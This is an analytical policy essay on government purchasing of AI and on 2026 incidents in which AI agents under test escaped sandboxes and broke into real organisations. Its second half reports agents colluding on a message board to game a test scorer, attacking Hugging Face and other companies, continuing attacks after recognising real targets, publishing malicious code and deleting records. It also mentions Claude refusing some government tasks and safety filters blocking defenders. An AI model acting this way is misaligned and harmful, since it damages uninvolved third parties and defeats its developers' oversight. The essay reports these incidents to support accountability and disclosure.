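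At the start of a trial, caseworkers in a benefits office might use a chatbot only to tidy up letters, and could easily stop using it. The office then connects it to claimants' records so that it can summarise cases, and engineers write and test those connections for one developer's model. Caseworkers learn which instructions work with it, and new recruits may never learn to do the job without it. By the end of the trial, switching to a rival would cost the office, say, $3 million in new connections, tests and training.

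If the rival charges $1 million a year and the next contract lasts three years, the existing supplier can charge almost $2 million a year before the office would save money by leaving. Over four years, the office pays about $6 million, compared with $4 million to a supplier that charged $1 million a year from the start. It saves $1 million in the free year but pays about $3 million extra over the next three. An office that foresees this can ask for a fixed renewal price before the trial begins, while it can still decline the trial. It can also reduce the cost of switching. If that cost were $600,000, the supplier could charge only $200,000 a year more than the rival.

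In March 2020 Palantir, an American data company, helped Britain's National Health Service (NHS) build a store of COVID-19 data for £1. A two-year contract worth about £23 million followed that December. In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a seven-year contract worth up to £330 million to connect data from hospitals across England. Other companies bid for it, so the sequence doesn't prove that the NHS was locked in, but only Palantir's staff had spent three years learning how the health service's data worked. The NHS published the contract with most of its pages blacked out, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how easily the health service could leave.

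The federal deals are too recent to show whether the same thing will happen with chatbots. A rise from $1 to half the list price isn't evidence of lock-in, because $1 never covered the cost. Better evidence comes from early 2026, when the US government suddenly told its agencies to stop using one of the three products.

### The quarrel over permitted uses

In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, made awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, though the companies could receive much less. With four suppliers, the department could compare their models, and losing one would not leave it without AI.

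Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic allowed military users to do things it prohibited for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. Both existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or enforce either prohibition by technical means.

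In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses" on its new AI platform, GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

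Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, thought that a supplier should have no say in lawful military operations, because those decisions belong to officials who answer to the public and a commander needs to know that a system will work in the middle of a battle. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

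On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The government's response went well beyond ending a contract:

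1. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Defense Department and others to phase it out.
2. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.
3. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

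The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and by the end of the following week it was gone from the Treasury's systems. GSA removed it from USAi, a site where agencies can use models from several developers. About six months into the $1 deal, many civilian agencies could apparently do without Claude at a few days' notice. That is evidence against rapid lock-in, though the court's account doesn't measure how much trouble the change caused staff or the people they served. The health department announced the shutdown before telling employees to work out what depended on Claude. The military's longer deadline suggests that Claude was harder to remove where contractors had built it into other systems.

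### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because disputes under the two laws go to different courts. The California case went to Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday lawsuit. She suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes. But she found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She was unimpressed by the evidence of danger. The department had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim because Anthropic can't reach Claude once it is running on the department's systems. The day after the department finalised the designation, the official who had written its main justification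 emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), two of three judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September. The law that Lin applied concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the law before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that good intentions don't matter under that law, and noted that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. Lin had attributed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version, a problem that Anthropic worked promptly to fix.

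Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, on remote control, the majority reasoned that even if Anthropic can't alter a copy of Claude the department already has, it shapes each new version, and the department can't use old ones forever. Alibaba has similar influence over Airbnb. The majority also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

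Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion, because it is listed with words like "sabotage", and thought Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her worry is reasonable, because much of the case against Claude applies to any large AI model. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government also conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than other such models. The majority could reply that other suppliers had accepted the clause, so the department had less reason to fear a refusal from them.

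| Government measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked by Lin |
| Ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
| Designation under the law on hostile adversaries | Struck down by Lin |
| Exclusion from the Defense Department's systems under the broader law | Upheld on appeal and still in force |

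On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*), though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

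Anthropic has therefore lost its place in the military's systems for now, while civilian agencies can buy Claude at a discount. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, reports that the department formally cancelled the company's contracts, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. The other three developers kept their places in the military's systems. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department later arranged to add models from xAI and OpenAI. OpenAI announced a further agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic.

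### Who had power over whom

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. In Emerson's terms, Anthropic could have had that power only if the department depended on Claude. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting but added that the department had many other vendors to choose from. Anthropic could decide, at least on paper, how the military used Claude, but not how it used AI in general.

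The government had more power over Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and the government offered no evidence against this. More than a hundred business customers asked what the measures meant for them. Much of this pressure came from the threat to contractors, and an ordinary customer can't order other companies to boycott a supplier. Lin's ruling removed a large part of that power, so the balance of power depends partly on the courts.

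A government's leverage over an AI supplier also depends on how good the supplier's latest model is. A threat to exclude a company is harder to carry out when the government needs something only that company has. In April, a month after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to use Mythos.

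The dispute matters to non-users because the two prohibitions were mainly about them. An agency can use Claude to analyse the messages of people who have never used it. Anthropic's rule on surveillance would have given Americans some protection, but only from surveillance that used Claude, and only if the department complied. It didn't cover surveillance of foreigners. If all four developers had insisted on the same rule, the department would have had no alternative supplier. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but their employers were competing for the same work.

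Hegseth argues that a company should not write such rules at all, because elected governments are accountable for how they fight wars and nobody elected Amodei. Lazar's objection to Apple and Google's decision about contact tracing has the same form. Anthropic's best reply is that no public body had really made this decision, since the law on surveillance predates the technology. The company also knew more about how its model fails. Both arguments are reasons for Congress to decide. It could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that bind the department whichever supplier it uses. Until it does, the protection depends on a contract that either side can end.

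### Two British arrangements

In July 2025 the British government and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of what they intend to do together. They agreed to explore uses of OpenAI's models in public services such as justice and education, and possible investment in British data centres. The government had signed a similar document with Anthropic that February.

The memorandum isn't legally binding, so Britain can leave at any time without paying anything, but it also can't make OpenAI invest or keep a service running. The important exit terms will be in the contracts that individual departments sign later, possibly with less publicity. In a March 2025 report on the government's use of AI, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had already found that about 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated and that officials had a long way to go in improving their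 purchasing. By that January the government had published only 33 records describing the algorithmic tools it used, so a resident who wanted to know whether a model had a part in her case would usually have found nothing.

The other arrangement is older and has ended. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, began giving identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns. DeepMind used the records to test Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys might be failing. Streams didn't use AI, but DeepMind hoped to build on it. The hospitals reportedly paid nothing unless their support costs went above £15,000 a month.

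Britain's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the law, partly because patients would not have expected it to use their records this way. The next year, reviewers DeepMind had appointed warned that the company might gain too much power over its hospital partners. DeepMind then transferred Streams to Google, although it had said for years that it kept patients' data separate from Google's. Each hospital group had to agree to a new contract, and the one in Yeovil declined. Google announced in 2021 that it was shutting Streams down.

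So the hospitals had a real chance to leave when the supplier changed, and one did. Patients had no such choice, and most could not have known there was anything to refuse. The shutdown also shows a weakness in arrangements that cost the buyer almost nothing. The supplier earns little from the service, so it has little financial reason to keep it running.

### Agencies at the bottom of the map

American government agencies sit near the downstream end of the supply network that Cen and colleagues mapped, but they can still have power over suppliers. The ranking uses supply links, so it doesn't measure the power to order that a product no longer be used. In 2026 the US government excluded one of the network's best-connected suppliers from military systems, and its June order led that company to turn off its newest models for everyone. A county welfare office has the same downstream position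 but none of these powers. The map probably also leaves out many classified contracts and purchases that agencies make through resellers.

### Arguments for and against buying

The best argument for these contracts is that AI might speed up public services, which are often slow. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants who used Microsoft's Copilot reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. However, people are poor judges of how much time they save, and a smaller evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that its staff became more productive. Models have improved greatly since then. A better test would measure how long residents wait for a correct decision before and after an office adopts AI.

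Governments can also use their size to get better terms. GSA obtained prices that a small agency couldn't have, and a large public buyer could insist on independent testing that would also benefit other customers. But each administration decides how to use this leverage. The Defense Department used it to ask for fewer restrictions, and a different administration might have asked for more.

But a cheap trial can lead an agency to adopt a product without comparing it properly with others. Errors can also spread further when many offices use the same model, and a political dispute can interrupt unrelated services. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude because of a dispute about weapons and surveillance. If it had been using Claude to process disability claims, veterans could have waited longer for decisions.

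None of these objections is a reason for governments to avoid buying AI altogether, but they are stronger against contracts whose terms make leaving expensive.

### Terms that keep a way out

| Contract term | What it lets an agency do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data export | Take its records, instructions and test cases to a rival in a usable format | The rival's model may respond differently |
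| A second supplier | Move urgent work at once | Both may depend on the same cloud company |
| Audit rights | Check errors, and find which version of a model handled a case | The agency may have nobody able to do the checking |
| Notice of changes or withdrawal | Test a new version, or find a replacement, before the old one goes | A government order can override the notice period |
| A fixed renewal price | Avoid paying more because it has become dependent | The supplier may charge more at the start |

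Some governments already require a few protections against supplier lock-in. A White House memorandum of April 2025 required federal agencies to guard against it when they buy AI, for instance through terms on moving data and models to another supplier. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch suppliers, normally with no more than two months' notice, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed supplier each year, and it blamed technical obstacles as well as fees.

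OpenAI's new federal deal gives agencies a good price and the freedom to stop using ChatGPT. GSA will receive usage data showing how much agencies rely on ChatGPT, but an agency would need its own audit rights to find out how often it misled a caseworker, because token counts don't measure that.

All these rights belong to the agency, which may still choose to keep a system that treats claimants badly. A government could better protect claimants by requiring each office to keep enough trained staff to handle urgent cases without AI. It could check this by switching the system off for one day a year, on a date it chose, and counting how many urgent claims the office decided.

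## Incident reports: security failures and who is protected first

In the contract cases, a public body at least chose the AI that affected its residents. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out a long series of actions on a computer) broke into organisations that had no part in buying or testing them. Most of these agents were taking tests that their developers had arranged.

Developers test how well a new model can hack to learn which safeguards it needs. In a common exercise, the model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text, called the "flag". The developer switches off the safeguards that would normally stop an attack and relies on a sandbox, an isolated computer, to protect everyone else.

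### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models. Altered models could have affected people who have never heard of the site, because companies build products on models they download from it.

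OpenAI had several warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when one left a note in a software store shared by many of them. Later that month, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to find similar activity, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. The store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

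The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made it public on 16 July, when the company still didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they found they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement a day later.

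METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive for the attack in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but expected the scorer to check how they had done it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

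OpenAI partly blames tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar cheating.

The evidence about the agents' motive is fairly good, because outsiders read what the agents wrote at the time, although a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. There is less independent evidence about the damage or OpenAI's conduct, because the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation.

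When Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines.

### Break-ins during outside tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, all during tests built by Irregular, a security company that several developers use. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

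In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and continued the attack after recognising that the system was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library used by programmers. Fifteen systems ran it within about an hour, including one at a security company that the model had not set out to attack. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

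In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its makers intend. It changed its view in September, after researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the internet was real and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. In a simulation of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

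The September assessment reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also reported a fourth break-in, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It had published its July report only a week after the review began, so such early accounts deserve some caution even when the company is trying to be open.

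Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed a mistake by Irregular. It promised a full account later, according to Fortune (2026). Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Irregular says it notified the developers in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them (Sabin, 2026). According to the Journal's account, quoted by Willison (2026), Google had not disclosed them earlier because it judged that its own model had caused no harm and had stopped whenever it identified a company as real.

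Another of OpenAI's break-ins happened outside a hacking test. On 19 June an agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company documented the case internally by 12 August but didn't email the agency until 10 September, when it wrote to a mailbox for tips from the public. Australia's prime minister said this took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

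| Developer | Who was affected | When it happened | When the developer told them | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare agency | 19 June | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic | Other third parties | January | By September | September |
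| Meta | One company | Not given | Not given | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | May | Not given | 18 September |

### A risk that someone else chose

OpenAI decided how to isolate its agents, which safeguards to switch off and whether to stop the test after the June alert. Hugging Face had no say in these decisions, but it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. Better security might have protected it, but an organisation can't opt out of another company's tests. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

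OpenAI controlled the risk, but the agents chose Hugging Face as a target because they inferred that it might hold material that would help with the test. The agents seem to meet Lazar's criterion for a system with power of its own, since nobody effectively controlled them from 8 July until OpenAI began to contain them on 19 July. OpenAI did not intend the AI system's influence, but it remained responsible for the conditions that allowed it.

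The direct victims were organisations, and their customers are harder to trace. The people whose data Opus 4.7 downloaded may not know about it. If their details were misused, they would probably have no reason to suspect an AI test.

### Choosing who gets the model first

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the members of this programme, Project Glasswing.

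The list affected people who had never used Claude. Someone with an iPhone or an account at JPMorgan Chase could benefit without doing anything. Customers of a small bank outside the programme had to wait, unless their bank used the same software or a component that a member had helped to repair.

How much this head start helped depends on how good the model was. Anthropic had a commercial reason to present it as exceptionally powerful, so an outside assessment is useful. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch found it less clear that Mythos made much practical difference to finding them. This is a stronger argument for keeping the model away from criminals than for the idea that members could find flaws nobody else could.

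The advantage was also temporary. By May, OpenAI had its own specialised model, which it offered only to people defending critical infrastructure (O'Brien, 2026, *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw*). In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. But Fable came with filters against hacking, and Hugging Face's experience shows that such filters can also obstruct defenders without special access.

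There is a good case for giving defenders early access. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone at once, criminals could have started using it before anyone repaired anything. They were already trying similar methods. In May, Google said it had disrupted a criminal group that was trying to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw (O'Brien (2026), in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*). Starting with Apple and Microsoft also makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, because billions use their products.

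However, these companies already have large security teams. A health ministry might have started with the software that runs hospitals, where a flaw affects fewer people but can do them more harm. As with Apple and Google's contact-tracing protocol, a company made a decision that a public authority could reasonably have claimed as its own, though no American authority was clearly ready to make it. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to evaluate leading models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, but the announcement later disappeared from its website.

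### From finding flaws to fixing them

Finding a software flaw protects people only once someone repairs it and users install the repair. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. In a critical review, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). On those figures, only about 4% were fixed, though the true share may be higher if the ledger was missing some repairs.

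Many maintainers are volunteers. Suppose one can check and repair five flaws a week, and AI tools increase the number of reports from three a week to twenty. After ten weeks, 150 reports are waiting, and any of them could describe the most dangerous flaw. AI can draft repairs too, but the maintainer still has to check that each repair doesn't break something else. Early access helps a volunteer much more if it comes with money, or with engineers to share the work.

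Large companies are better able to keep up. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security.

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The number of people attacked may not have doubled, because one flaw might affect a single firm and another millions of phones. Most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and recording a flaw is often the first step towards fixing it.

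People whose devices update automatically are probably safer because of this work, at least from the flaws companies have repaired. This includes the retired woman in West Virginia, as long as her laptop still gets updates. People with older devices may be less safe, because publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was. High memory prices make this worse by encouraging people to keep old phones. Nobody has shown whether the gains outweigh the losses. The number of people harmed by attacks and the time between a repair's release and its installation would be better evidence than the number of flaws.

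### Reporting laws, a lawsuit and European inquiries

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of leading models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

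These deadlines are much shorter than some of the delays in 2026. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency about a break-in that its staff had already documented. But a deadline can't help until a company knows what happened, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so Google's three break-ins might not count. A report to a state office also doesn't automatically warn the organisation whose systems an agent entered. A rule for these cases would need to require the developer to notify the victim, even when the developer thinks the damage was slight.

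In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Representative Casar's office (2026) told OpenAI that its answers about the incidents were insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs he had requested. OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

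California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. No court has ruled on the allegation. OpenAI's technical report may help the state, because OpenAI concedes in it that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI could reply that its agents exploited flaws nobody knew about.

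Liability can change how much a developer spends on safety. Suppose proper isolation costs $1 million and removes a 10% chance of a break-in that would cost the developer $5 million and the victim $20 million. Isolation saves the developer only $500,000 on average, which is less than it costs. If the developer had to compensate the victim, isolation would save it $2.5 million on average and be worth buying. Real developers may already have more to lose than in this example, since OpenAI had to shut down the model responsible and delay other training.

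Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. It can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act would offer outsiders little protection before a model's release, when developers often test it without its usual safeguards.

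### Rates and hidden cases

Incident reports show that a failure can happen, but rarely how often. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found that six led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found 19 instances of unauthorized action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two of its tests. In the worst instance, Mythos 5 invented people to try to persuade volunteers to accept malicious code, but failed.

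These figures differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because they measure different things. The Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted attempts as well as successful break-ins. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, when safeguards are on. OpenAI reports that its normal ChatGPT setup can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself, after the incident.

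Comparing the number of cases at each company is also misleading, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may prove trivial. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases involving financial, medical and government data, including two that it rated critical but hadn't found or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

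Some cases became known only because outsiders looked. According to Willison, independent researchers revealed an attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public software library, and the Wikimedia Foundation found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents after searching its own sites. A small charity or a town council is unlikely to have anyone who could do such a search. If an agent entered its systems, the organisation would probably depend on the agent's developer to find the evidence and share it.
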